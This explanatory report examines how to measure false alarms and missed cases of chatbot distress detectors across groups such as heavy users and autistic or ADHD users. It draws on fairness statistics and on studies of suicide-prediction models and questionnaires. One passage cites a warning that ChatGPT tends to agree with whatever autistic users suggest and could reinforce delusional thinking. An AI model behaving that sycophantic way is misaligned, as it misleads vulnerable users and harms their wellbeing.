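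A proper test would choose users before anyone knew who had come to harm. A company could invite a random sample at each level of use, assess their risk with a clinical interview or an established questionnaire, and follow them for several months. The interviewers wouldn't know whom the detector had flagged. Among 2,000 heavy users, about three would be at risk if the base rate were 0.15%, and about 30 if it were 1.5%. A study of that size could therefore show whether heavy users have anything near the tenfold higher risk that would make flags on them as reliable as flags on light users. Detecting a doubling would require a much larger sample, because three cases are hard to distinguish from six.

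The random sample in the Ash audit is the closest existing model because it included conversations that no system had flagged. But its clinicians had only the text, so they couldn't identify people who were in danger but didn't show it, or check whether someone who sounded desperate was all right. The sample also covered only users who agreed to share their data, who may differ from those who refused.

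Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases where warning signs appeared but no harm followed. The borderline cases would be especially useful because they would show which signs also appear in people who turn out to be well. Even with these cases, researchers couldn't estimate the risk among heavy users without knowing how many heavy users there are in total.

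Company reporting has not provided that count. *Moral hazard*, an opinion piece in DT Next, criticises OpenAI's October 2025 estimates for lacking historical comparisons and calls for regular transparency reports. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for that number either. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). One table would answer much of the question for distress detectors. It would list, for each level of use, how many people there were, how many the detector flagged, how many it flagged repeatedly, and how many of a random sample were truly at risk.

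## How to measure false alarms by group

To compare false positive rates between groups, a company has to determine which users were not at risk, and do so equally well for every group.

### Deciding who is not at risk

The definition of "at risk" can change which group appears to be in more danger. Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, tested models that predict suicidal behaviour from health records. In their data, a suicide attempt followed within 90 days of 0.71% of women's visits for specialist mental health care and 0.55% of men's. A death by suicide followed within 90 days of 0.015% of women's visits and 0.036% of men's. Women are therefore the higher-risk group if "at risk" means likely to attempt suicide, but men are if it means likely to die by suicide. White patients' rate was about 1.4 times Black patients' for attempts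 and about 13 times for deaths.

One workable definition of a chatbot's false alarm is an alarm after which a clinical interview, held within a few days of the conversation, finds no current suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Interviews are expensive and imperfect, and the usual suicide questionnaires may not measure the same thing in autistic adults as in others. Whatever definition the company uses, it should decide on it before looking at any results, including how to classify people who are miserable but safe.

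### Drawing the sample

The answer also depends on whether the company samples conversations or people. Suppose 5% of users have fifty conversations a week and everyone else has five. In a random sample of conversations, 34% would come from that 5% of users. *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans* describes the same problem in medicine, where predicting risk for each visit biases the sample towards patients who visit often.

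To learn how often individual people get false alarms, a company could randomly sample users from each group and follow all their conversations for a fixed period. It would then report the share of well users it flagged at least once and the average number of false alarms per person.

The sample must include users whom the detector did not flag, because reviewing only flagged users gives the positive predictive value but not the sensitivity. Even a large review of unflagged users leaves the sensitivity very uncertain. In the Ash audit, Stamatis and colleagues used the rule of three: if reviewers find no cases among n people, the true rate is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. If a detector correctly flags 0.135% of all users and reviewers find nobody at risk among 3,000 unflagged users, up to 0.1% of unflagged users could still be at risk, and the detector's sensitivity could be as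 low as 58%.

The false positive rate is easier to estimate because nearly everyone is well. If a company flags 3% of a group in which at most 0.6% of people are at risk, it wrongly flags at least 2.4% of those who are well. This calculation doesn't require labeled conversations, but it does require agreement on the highest plausible base rate, and it fails if "at risk" includes everyone who has had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

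Clinicians should label conversations without knowing which ones the detector flagged, as in the Ash audit's random sample. Where possible, they should also not know the user's group, because a clinician who knows that a writer is autistic may read the same sentence differently.

### How many people a comparison needs

Distinguishing a false positive rate of 1% from one of 1.5% takes about 7,700 people in each group who are not at risk. This assumes the usual 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and 80% chance of detecting one that does. At those rates, the detector would wrongly flag about 77 people in one group and 116 in the other. Distinguishing 1% from 3% would take only about 770 people per group.

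Groups are rarely the same size, and *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) accounts for this. If one group is ten times as large as the other, the smaller group needs 4,000 to 5,000 people to distinguish a false alarm rate of 1% from one of 1.5%, depending on the statistical test.

Comparing missed cases across groups is far harder than comparing false alarms. To distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from one of 80%, a study needs about 200 people at risk in each group. At a base rate of 0.15%, finding that many through random sampling would take about 130,000 people per group.

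A company needs much less labelling than this, because it already knows how many people it flagged. Suppose it flags 1.13% of a group, and clinicians find that 88% of a random 400 of those flagged users were well. The false positive rate then lies between about 0.96% and 1.03%. (The company should still mix the 400 with unflagged users, so that the clinicians don't know who was flagged.) The figure of 7,700 is therefore mainly an obstacle for outsiders, who can't see the company's flags.

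Some groups are too small to test for bias. A handful of people may provide no conclusive evidence of it, however large the apparent gap (*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, 2025). If the normal rate of false alarms is 1%, three false alarms among 100 well people could easily be chance, but four probably would not be. Medical audits often have this problem. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits clinical risk models, estimates that detecting a five-point gap in error rates takes roughly 8,000 patients per group. None of its 78 subgroups was that large. The median had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

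### Two fair-sounding measures that conflict

Suppose that 0.15% of one group and 0.6% of another are at risk, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% in both groups. Its flags are correct 11.9% of the time in the first group and 35.2% of the time in the second.

The company might prefer flags to be equally likely to be correct in both groups, so that its reviewers can treat all flags alike. It could loosen the second group's threshold until only 11.9% of that group's flags were correct. With sensitivity held at 90%, this would raise the group's false positive rate to about 4% and increase false alarms among 100,000 people from 994 to about 4,000.

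Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula behind this conflict, which rearranges the earlier one for positive predictive value. With b, s and r again standing for the base rate, sensitivity and false positive rate, and v for the positive predictive value,

r = (b / (1 − b)) × ((1 − v) / v) × s

If v is the same in two groups but b differs, r and s cannot both be the same. The table shows the options for the group with the higher base rate.

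| | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group (base rate 0.15%) | 90% | 1% | 11.9% |
| Second group (0.6%), equal error rates | 90% | 1% | 35.2% |
| Second group, equally reliable flags and equal sensitivity | 90% | 4% | 11.9% |
| Second group, equally reliable flags and equal false positive rate | 22% | 1% | 11.9% |

The last row would mean missing most of the people at risk in the group that has more of them.

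Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both statements could be true because the groups had different recorded rates of reoffending, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones.

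*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result for scores that represent probabilities. It set three conditions. Scores should be accurate within each group, so that 5% of the people with a score of 5% are at risk. People who are at risk should have the same average score in both groups, and people who are not at risk should too. A method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close only if one of those is nearly true. The proof also covers human judgement, so replacing the detector with clinicians would not avoid the problem.

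The right measure depends on the complaint. A novelist who is not in distress can compare false positive rates to see whether people like her are flagged more often than others who are not in distress. A reviewer, or a father who has just received an alert, needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct. Someone whose sister was in danger but was not flagged needs the sensitivity, which is the share of people in danger whom the detector flags. A heavy user with an ordinary false positive rate per conversation can still object to the number of false alarms in a year.

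The false positive rate per person is the best starting point for the dispute over who bears false alarms, because it compares only people who are well. How much a gap between groups matters depends on the intervention. Chouldechova notes that some risk tools exist to direct help to people, and a high-risk label from one of these may be a benefit. A helpline banner is closer to that case, while a message to a parent is closer to a penalty.

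Defenders of wide detection can reasonably argue that some gaps in false alarms result from protecting groups in greater danger. The formula that weighs false alarms against missed cases applies one threshold to everyone. Even if every risk estimate is accurate, a group with a higher base rate of distress will usually have more members who are well but score above that threshold.

But this defence, which rests on the impossibility results, works only if the risk estimates are accurate within each group. If a detector puts intense writers' risk at ten times its true level, their extra false alarms come from an error the company can correct. A company should therefore check its scores against clinicians' findings in each group before it claims the trade-off is unavoidable.

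### Labels that repeat the detector's mistakes

Clinicians often label the same message differently. Lyu and colleagues had two clinicians label 94 messages and used the more experienced clinician's labels as the reference. That clinician labeled 18 messages as crises, and the other labeled 26. If the 26 included all 18, a detector that flagged only the other eight would have a false positive rate of 10.5% (8 of 76 non-crisis messages) by the reference labels and zero by the other clinician's.

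Lyu and colleagues recalculated their results with the second set of labels, and anyone comparing groups should do the same. If clinicians' disagreements are spread evenly across messages, they mostly make a comparison less clear. But if clinicians disagree mainly about unusual writing, the choice of clinician could create or erase a gap in false alarm rates between people who write that way and everyone else.

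Several well-known figures on clinicians' disagreement measure how they judged a chatbot's responses, not whether they thought a user was in danger. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated chatbot replies using a shared rubric, and their agreement was between 0.087 and 0.295 on a scale where 1 is perfect. OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Agreement was much better in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), where three clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations and reached 0.77 after correction for chance. Clinicians might agree more often when judging the danger to a user.

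AI judges seem to agree more about whether there is a crisis than about the quality of a reply. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compared three judges on 3,000 items, and they disagreed on whether there was a crisis in only 6.8%. Yet Claude found a crisis in 16.2% of the items, Gemini in 12.0% and GPT-5 in 10.7%. A smaller judge trained from this work detected 92% of crises and, like its predecessors, leaned towards false positives. The paper presents this as the right way to err when choosing which conversations a human should see.

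Using an AI judge to check a detector's flags can hide false alarms if the judge also mistakes dramatic language for a crisis. Suppose a detector flags 300 of 10,000 intense writers, all of them well, so its true false positive rate is 3%. The same dramatic language misleads the judge, which labels 200 of the 300 as real crises. The company then counts 100 false alarms among the remaining 9,800 people and reports a rate of about 1%. If the rate for other users is also 1%, the report shows no gap, even though intense writers still receive false alarms at three times the rate of other users.

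Outcomes recorded outside the chatbot can also be biased. Chouldechova observes that COMPAS studies measure recorded reoffending, although police leave many crimes unsolved and may catch some groups more often than others. Hospital records of suicide attempts leave out people who never sought care. Interviewing even a few hundred users from each group would give the company a check that doesn't depend on the text or the records.

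### Comparing groups the company cannot identify

Companies seldom know which users are neurodivergent, and many users would not want them to know. There are four ways to measure false alarms by group despite this, and each answers a slightly different question.

The easiest method is to define groups by behaviour. A company already knows how much each person writes, how long their conversations last and perhaps how many involve fiction or role-play. It could compare false positive rates across these groups for all users without asking about diagnoses. The groups should be based on behaviour from before the measurement period, because a false alarm may cause someone to write less. They should also exclude features the detector itself uses, such as crisis vocabulary.

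Searching through many groups will turn up some apparent gaps by chance. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) offers a method for searching many overlapping groups and tests it on the COMPAS data. It searched every combination of race, sex and age group for false positive rates at least five percentage points above average, and traced the higher rate among Black defendants to the younger ones. A similar search of chatbot users might trace a higher false alarm rate to people who write long role-play at night, for example, rather than to heavy users in general. But behaviour is only a rough stand-in for neurodivergence, because many autistic people rarely use chatbots and many heavy users are not autistic.

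Researchers can test the effect of style directly with paired texts. A tester writes each message in a plain style and a dramatic one, such as "I'm tired of this thesis and want to finish it" and "This thesis is killing me and I want it over", and clinicians confirm that both versions imply the same risk. If the detector flags only one, it has made a mistake. Suppose that in 2,000 harmless pairs it flags only the dramatic version 40 times and only the plain version ten times. The probability of a split that uneven arising by chance is less than 1 in 10,000. This would be a far stronger test than Lex's single pair of requests for a summary, and researchers could use the same approach for dialects. However, testers may write caricatures, and the test doesn't measure how often real people write that way.

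Self-report can link false alarms to neurodivergence itself. The company could invite a random sample of users to answer an optional question and keep the answers away from the detector. Some people will answer wrongly, often because they have never been diagnosed, and these errors tend to make the measured gap smaller than the real one. Suppose the true false positive rate is 3% for neurodivergent users and 1% for others. If a fifth of those who answer yes are not neurodivergent and a tenth of those who answer no are, the measured rates will be 2.6% and 1.2%, which reduces the gap from 2 percentage points to 1.4. Finding a gap this way would therefore be more convincing than finding none.

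Volunteer panels can collect better information, including confirmed diagnoses and clinical interviews. But they may attract people who are already angry about false alarms, so a panel should recruit volunteers before asking about their experiences. Volunteers also can't see silent interventions such as a change of model, so the company would have to disclose its flags to them or to the researchers.

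Several charities could run small panels and pool the results. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* how this could work without anyone sharing private text. They simulated 20 auditors who each tested a language model on their own collection of online comments. When the collections differed greatly, many auditors found a disparity in the wrong direction. Adding up everyone's counts before comparing the groups gave the right answer.

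Pooling is easy to sabotage, though, because two dishonest auditors among 22 could make an unfair model pass. Biswas and colleagues propose giving less weight to any auditor whose later reports do not fit its earlier ones. Their audit compares how often a model flags each group, which needs no labels, but comparing false positive rates would still require the panels to establish who was well.

A sensible programme would first measure false alarms by behaviour and with paired texts, which a company could do now. It would then use panels to check whether the groups with high false-alarm rates include neurodivergent people.

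### Suicide prediction from health records

Health systems have already made this kind of comparison. It is easier for them than for chatbot companies because they usually record a patient's race and can learn from death records who later died by suicide.

The best-known study, led by Yates Coley of the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2021. It used nearly 14 million outpatient mental health visits by 1.4 million patients. Coley and colleagues trained two models on half the patients to predict suicide within 90 days of a visit, then tested them on the other half. When the simpler model flagged the 10% of visits with the highest scores, it caught 62.2% of white patients' visits that preceded a suicide but 10% of Black patients', which is no better than flagging 10% of visits at random.

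The result for Black patients is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0% to 23%, because only 65 of their visits in the whole study preceded a suicide. The model also did badly for patients whose race was not recorded, catching 27.5%, even though this group had the highest suicide rate. This matters for surveys of chatbot users because people who skip a question about themselves may differ in risk from those who answer it.

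Coley's explanation was that current methods maximise accuracy across the whole population, so the largest group has the most influence. Clinicians' biases may also contribute. A commentator in Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* said that biases that lead clinicians to treat patients differently can also make them miss signs of suicide risk. Missed signs would not be in the records used to train a model.

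The models missed danger in some groups, whereas chatbot users complain about false alarms, which a distress detector may raise when writing is intense but the writer is not in danger. A model poorly fitted to how a group speaks or behaves could make either error, or both. An audit should therefore report each group's missed cases alongside its false alarms.

Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, used 755,322 visits to a Massachusetts health system, 0.15% of which preceded a suicide attempt within 90 days. They tested existing models from the Mental Health Research Network, a group of American health systems. In mental health care, the existing model caught only 3% of the visits that preceded an attempt, although it had worked well where it was developed. Models trained on local data did much better. A distress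 detector that works well on one company's users may likewise fail on another's.

Josselyn and colleagues found that specificity was similar for Black and white patients, while sensitivity and positive predictive value were lower for Black patients and sometimes zero. They describe this as unfair treatment, but the evidence is weak because the test data contained only one Black patient with an attempt in primary care and twelve in mental health care. With one patient, sensitivity can only be 0% or 100%.

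Groups reported to have "similar specificity" can also differ widely in their rates of false alarms. A specificity that rounds to 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, so the false positive rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%. One group's rate could be nearly three times another's, even though both specificities are reported as 0.99. Audits of distress detectors should report the false positive rate to at least two significant figures.

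The most encouraging result comes from *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* (Haroz, Rebman and colleagues, 2024). With the approval of the White Mountain Apache Tribe, the researchers tested two existing models on 331,588 visits to an Indian Health Service unit, where 94% of the patients were American Indian or Alaska Native. They scored how well each method ranked patients who would attempt suicide above those who would not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A Mental Health Research Network model scored 0.81, a Vanderbilt University model 0.68 and the clinic's existing screening 0.66. Coley and colleagues had found only 0.60 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, but they were predicting deaths, and only 21 visits in that group preceded a death.

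False alarms varied greatly between the models. With thresholds set to match the screening's sensitivity of about 37%, 2.0% of the Network model's flags were correct, compared with 0.6% of Vanderbilt's. Their false positive rates were roughly 5% and 19% of visits. For the screening, 2.5% of flags were correct, so the better model ranked patients more accurately but did not produce fewer false alarms at that threshold. However, the screening missed every suicide death.

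Both models initially gave inaccurate probabilities for these patients, so Haroz and colleagues recalibrated the models, adjusting the scores to match how often attempts occurred. Recalibration can fix a detector that overestimates risk for everyone in a group, but not one that can't distinguish the group's higher-risk members from its lower-risk ones. They also calculated confidence intervals by resampling patients instead of visits, which is appropriate when patients have multiple visits. Treating one person's fifty conversations as independent evidence would make a chatbot audit look far more precise than it was.

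Even a large, carefully built model produces mostly false alarms. When Shortreed and colleagues flagged about 1% of mental health visits, their best model had a false positive rate of about 1%, a sensitivity of 18% and a positive predictive value of 11%. That is close to the last row of the table above, where most people at risk are missed. The researchers report that complex models added little to simple ones across race, ethnicity and sex, but this does not mean that error rates were equally low in every group.

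Some researchers want developers to address unequal errors during training instead of waiting for an audit. In *Subgroup-aware suicide risk prediction via functionally adaptive interaction regularized regression*, Afrose, Kazanis and colleagues (2026) trained a model on data from 452,344 adults in a national survey and gave each group the same total weight so that large groups could not dominate. In 10 of 15 comparisons, their method had the smallest gap between groups of any they tested. They measured each gap by dividing the best group's result by the worst group's, so the gap would also shrink if the best group got worse. The method requires knowing each person's group during training, so a chatbot company could use it for heavy users or fiction writers long before it could use it for autistic people.

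## What is known about neurodivergent users

No public study appears to have measured how often a chatbot distress detector wrongly flags autistic people or people with ADHD. The claim that these users receive more than their share of false alarms is inferred from other classifiers, suicide questionnaires and accounts of how neurodivergent people use chatbots. Nearly all of this evidence concerns autistic adults. The test that found ChatGPT making needless referrals on prompts about ADHD compared topics rather than users, so it doesn't show how often people with ADHD are wrongly flagged.

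Developers may not have thought to check for false alarms among neurodivergent users. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people who build chatbots, robots and other human-like AI. Nearly all had overlooked what their products might imply about how people ought to communicate.

### Autistic writing and a detector of AI text

The closest comparison of error rates comes from detecting AI-written text. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) tested whether a detector makes more mistakes about autistic writers. They ran 59,947 Reddit posts, one per author, through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise the output of GPT-2, an early language model. The posts came from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general forums with similar personal stories and requests for advice.

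The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of other posts. Adjusted for length and several features of style, the odds of a flag were 1.25 times as high for the autism forums. The detector flagged short posts more often, and posts in the autism forums were shorter on average, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on 33,216 posts cut to exactly 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, and the odds were 1.5 times as high for the autism forums.

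This gap is unlikely to be chance, but it amounts to four or five extra flags per 1,000 posts. If a distress detector had the same relative gap as the first test, an autistic user would receive about five false alarms for every four received by an equally active non-autistic user. The tenfold gap between someone with five conversations a week and someone with fifty is far larger.

The group labels are uncertain too. Some people who post in autism forums are not autistic, and some who post in general forums are. Such mixing usually shrinks a measured gap, so Chambers and Kelley suspect the true gap is larger. But the forums also cover different subjects, so the detector may have reacted to what people wrote about instead of how they wrote.

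Style offered no obvious explanation. AI-written text tends to be predictable, with sentences of similar length, but the posts from the autism forums were no more predictable or uniform than the others. Without knowing what triggered the detector, it is hard to guess whether the same thing would trigger a distress detector. A stiff, formal post might look machine-written without looking distressed.

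### A classifier for symptoms of depression

Rizwan, Nabergoj and Demšar (2026), in *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users*, come closer to the right task. They searched 1.28 million tweets for language matching nine symptoms of depression. The tweets came from 792 people who had publicly reported a diagnosis, 622 of ADHD and 170 of autism.

In the researchers' first attempt, only 9% to 13% of the tweets the system selected contained such language. They then added stricter score thresholds and a language model instructed to exclude idioms, reactions to entertainment and statements about other people. Precision rose to between 48% and 59%, with recall between 64% and 82%. This supports the view that better detectors can remove many false alarms, although around half of the selected tweets were still mistakes. The figures are provisional because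 they rest on 150 tweets labelled by one researcher and drawn from the samples used to choose the system's settings.

The study had no comparison group of users who are not neurodivergent. The first system might have done just as badly on anybody's tweets, so the study does not show that autism or ADHD caused its poor precision.

Rizwan and colleagues found two small differences between their groups. Autistic users' tweets contained more language about suicidal thoughts, and tweets by users with ADHD contained more about trouble thinking or concentrating. In a random pair with one person from each group, the autistic person would have the higher score for suicidal language about 61% of the time.

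The result for ADHD points to a problem for any detector that infers depression from symptoms, because poor concentration is both a symptom of depression and a defining feature of ADHD. A user with ADHD who tells a chatbot every morning that they can't focus may be describing how they have always been, and a detector that treats each message as a sign of low mood would be wrong each time.

### Questionnaires that autistic adults read differently

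Research on suicide questionnaires provides firmer evidence that the same words can mean different things in different groups. A questionnaire has measurement invariance between two groups if people in the same state of mind tend to give the same answers, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists test for this by checking first that the questions cluster in the same way in both groups, then that each question tracks the underlying state equally closely, and finally that people in the same state give similar answers on average. It is safe to compare the groups' average scores only if the questionnaire passes all three checks.

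Cassidy, Bradley and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement Properties of the Suicidal Behaviour Questionnaire-Revised in Autistic Adults*, gave the SBQ-R, a widely used four-question form, to 188 autistic adults and 183 others. The form passed the first step of the comparison between the groups but failed the second. The question about the likelihood of a future attempt tracked suicidality more closely among autistic adults than among the others. The question about having told somebody tracked it less closely, but only in the more lenient of two tests.

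Interviews with 15 of the autistic adults helped explain why. Eleven had trouble with the question about attempting suicide "someday", a word that one said could mean next week or thirty years from now. Some thought the question about telling others was irrelevant, including one who had "no one to tell". Someone with no one to tell might answer no while in serious danger.

*A Measurement Invariance Analysis of the Interpersonal Needs Questionnaire* (Pelton, Crawford and colleagues, 2020) tested the INQ-10 with 343 autistic and 335 non-autistic adults. The questionnaire measures feelings of being a burden on others and of not belonging, which an influential theory links to suicidal thoughts. All five questions about being a burden worked differently in the two groups, as did two of the five about belonging. One of those two was about feeling like an outsider at social gatherings. Autistic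 advisers to the study had predicted that this question would work differently, because the feeling can be an ordinary part of being autistic.

Some statements, such as "I feel like I belong" and "I feel disconnected from other people", worked similarly for autistic and non-autistic adults despite being abstract. A scale of fearlessness about death also worked similarly after Pelton and colleagues removed a confusing question.

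Like a questionnaire, a distress detector treats what a person says as evidence of their state of mind. If its developers have trained it to treat feeling like an outsider as a warning sign, it could overestimate the risk to an autistic person who is describing an ordinary party. Nobody seems to have tested this. The questionnaires suggest starting with statements about being a burden.

Neurodivergence also affects how an audit should decide which users are well. Cassidy, Bradley and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of the suicidal behaviours questionnaire*, worked with autistic adults to rewrite the SBQ-R as the SBQ-ASC. The new version asks how long intense suicidal thoughts last, for example, and offers a picture of a thermometer or measuring jug for judging likelihood. Among 421 adults who were autistic or thought they might be, its recommended cut-off identified 82%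 of those who had ever attempted suicide and wrongly included 19% of those who had not.

Those figures concern past attempts, and the researchers warn against using the form to predict future ones. They also found that its total scores can't be compared between autistic and non-autistic adults, so a company couldn't identify who was at risk in both groups just by giving everyone the new form.

### How neurodivergent people use chatbots

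*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,984 posts about ChatGPT and autism from Reddit, X and Tumblr, focusing on people who described themselves as autistic. Some turned to ChatGPT during overload. One typed "at public pool, overwhelmed. I'm autistic. Help" and reported that it helped. Others asked the same question repeatedly without fear of straining a friendship, had ChatGPT organise their scattered thoughts, or pasted in confusing messages and asked what the sender meant. They also asked it to soften blunt drafts before sending them to colleagues.

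*Navigating Neurodivergence with AI Chatbots* (Giri, Brady and Marathe, 2026) reports on interviews with 23 neurodivergent adults, most of them autistic or with ADHD. Participants used chatbots to summarise emotionally charged messages, break overwhelming tasks into steps and stand in for a therapist during distress. Twelve used them to make their writing sound neurotypical. Eight used them in place of human company, in some cases to avoid burdening friends.

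Neither study examined distress detectors, so any link to false alarms is an inference. The message from the pool could look like an emergency, although the person wanted help calming down. A detector that analyzes the whole conversation could classify repeated questions as mounting distress. If someone pastes in a threatening message to ask what it means, a detector that doesn't distinguish the user's words from someone else's may attribute the anger to the user. A blunt draft could also trigger a false alarm, because the detector processes the user's frustrated wording before the chatbot has softened it.

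Some of the posts might also resemble psychosis. One person used ChatGPT to "distinguish reality from distortion" when other people were being manipulative, and another wrote that "either ChatGPT is autistic or I am really AI". Someone else wanted to avoid "overburdening" loved ones. This sounds like the feeling of being a burden, which the INQ-10 measures as a risk factor, but it may only be consideration for tired relatives.

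*Lost in Delusion* (2026) includes an example of a false alarm. A simulated user, a former teacher who was distressed but not delusional, wanted to try sage smoke and lavender oil for her sick mother. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, classified this as a spiritual or messianic delusion, and the system added that judgement to the chatbot's instructions. The character was not described as neurodivergent, and larger models may make fewer such errors, but anyone with unusual beliefs or interests could be misread in this way.

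Some flags on these uses would be correct. Ma and colleagues warn that ChatGPT could reinforce delusional thinking in autistic users because it tends to agree with whatever they suggest. Their examples are weak evidence of psychosis, though, because they are mostly about people diagnosing themselves with autism. A person who says they are overwhelmed may also be in danger, and a detector shouldn't ignore the message because the writer is autistic.

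These uses are not unique to neurodivergent people either. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that people in two survey samples used chatbots to manage their emotions, relieve acute discomfort and reflect on themselves. Autistic users would receive more false alarms than others only if they did these things more often or described them in words that look more alarming. The collected posts can't show whether they do either, because the posts come from people who chose to write about ChatGPT and autism, and there is no comparison group.

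If neurodivergent people use chatbots more than other people, that alone would bring them more false alarms. In *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI “Power Users”*, Glazko, Cha and colleagues (2025) studied their own use of generative AI. Their account shows that some neurodivergent people use these tools intensively, but not that neurodivergent people do so more than others on average.

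### Telling the chatbot about a diagnosis

A user might hope to prevent misreading by saying "I'm autistic" at the start. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects advice. The researchers generated 345,000 responses by giving six models everyday dilemmas with and without a mention of autism. One dilemma was whether to join colleagues for drinks after a tiring day.

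In one study, models including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku more often recommended avoiding social events, confrontations, new experiences and romance when the user mentioned autism. Some of the 11 autistic people interviewed found this affirming, while others found it infantilizing. The models are now old, and the study measured advice rather than distress flags. Still, the results give companies a reason to test a detector before giving it users' diagnoses. A diagnosis might help the detector interpret an unusual phrase, or make it more cautious about everything the person writes.

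AI judges may not help much in checking the replies. In *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, Gupta and Buryi (2026) had two AI judges rate 576 replies for several possible harms. The judges' agreement on whether a reply treated neurodivergence as an illness was 0.01, hardly better than chance. Autistic people and clinicians would probably have to read at least a sample of the replies.

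Even if neurodivergent users received no more false alarms than other users, each one might do them more harm. *Stereotype and Severance*, a working paper, argues that abruptly losing a familiar model does the most harm to people who depend on consistency. The paper is about the permanent retirement of models and includes no measurements. A temporary switch to another model mid-conversation might do similar but lesser harm, particularly to someone using the chatbot to calm down.

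### Higher risk and the case for a looser detector

Autistic adults report far more suicidal thoughts and attempts than other adults, which is a strong reason not to make detectors less sensitive on their behalf. The table shows what participants told Cassidy and colleagues during testing of the SBQ-ASC.

| | Autistic (308 people) | Possibly autistic (113) | Not autistic (268) |
|---|---|---|---|
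| Ever attempted suicide | 37% | 23% | 9% |
| Intense suicidal thoughts in the past year | 71% | 65% | 35% |
| Such thoughts at least once a week | 25% | 12% | 4% |

The participants were volunteers, mostly women, and most of the autistic ones were diagnosed as adults, a group with particularly high rates, so the figures can't be applied directly to all autistic people who use chatbots. But Pelton and colleagues found a similar gap in past attempts, 38% against 10%.

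When error rates are the same, lowering a detector's threshold catches more people in danger per added false alarm in a group at higher risk. Suppose that 0.6% of autistic users and 0.15% of others are at risk, and that a lower threshold raises sensitivity from 80% to 90% and the false positive rate from 0.5% to 1% in both groups. Among 100,000 autistic users, the change catches 60 more people in danger and adds 497 false alarms, or about eight for each additional person caught. Among 100,000 others, it catches 15 more and adds 499 false alarms, or about 33 for each.

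This argument assumes that the detector works equally well for both groups. If it misclassifies autistic people's language, it may miss more of those in danger as well as raise more false alarms. Many of the autistic adults interviewed about the SBQ-R described attempting suicide without a plan, and a detector that looks for signs of planning might miss that danger. But the later survey did not confirm a difference between the groups. Among those who had attempted suicide, 17% of autistic adults and 13% of non-autistic adults said they had had no plan, and the second figure is based on only 23 people.

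The evidence on disclosure is also mixed. Among people who had kept suicidal thoughts or behaviour to themselves, 29% of autistic adults said they weren't sure how to express their thoughts, compared with 10% of non-autistic adults. Autistic adults had also more often worried about the consequences for themselves (29% against 12%), and an unexpected alert to a relative could confirm that worry. Yet among everyone who had ever had suicidal thoughts, about 73% of autistic adults had told somebody, compared with about 49% of non-autistic adults. This may be because the autistic adults' experiences were more serious on average. Even so, a detector's designers shouldn't assume that autistic people in danger will stay silent.

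A group's higher risk can also hide a detector's errors from a company that checks only what share of its flags are correct. With the same base rates, suppose the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% for most users, but 60% and 2% for autistic users. It wrongly flags autistic people who are well at twice the rate and misses four times the share of those in danger. Yet 15% of its flags on autistic users are correct, compared with 12% of its flags on others, so by that measure it appears to work better for autistic users.

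### A study that could separate the explanations

Detectors could flag autistic users more often because those users are in greater danger, because they use chatbots more or because the detectors misread their language. A study would have to measure all three. Researchers could recruit autistic people, people with ADHD, people with both and people with neither, and include light and heavy chatbot users in each group. Clinicians experienced with autistic adults would interview participants soon after selected conversations, without knowing whom the detector had flagged. Given the problems with the SBQ-R, they would need to ask concrete questions that the researchers had tested in every group.

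Researchers would first compare autistic users with other users, including only people whom the interviewers found to be well. If autistic users had more false alarms per year but not per conversation, heavier use would explain the difference. If they also had more per conversation, the researchers could ask people from each group to describe the same events in their own words, such as a noisy journey or a confusing message from a manager. Comparing the detector's scores on those descriptions would show whether wording contributed to the difference, apart from what people chose to talk about.

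The next step would be to compare how often the detector misses autistic users and other users who are in danger. If it raised more false alarms about autistic users but missed a smaller share of those in danger, it would be behaving as though their threshold were lower, and defenders could argue that they were getting extra protection in return. If it raised more false alarms and also missed a larger share, it would be worse at telling autistic people in danger from those who are well. Moving the threshold wouldn't fix that, so the company would need a better detector.

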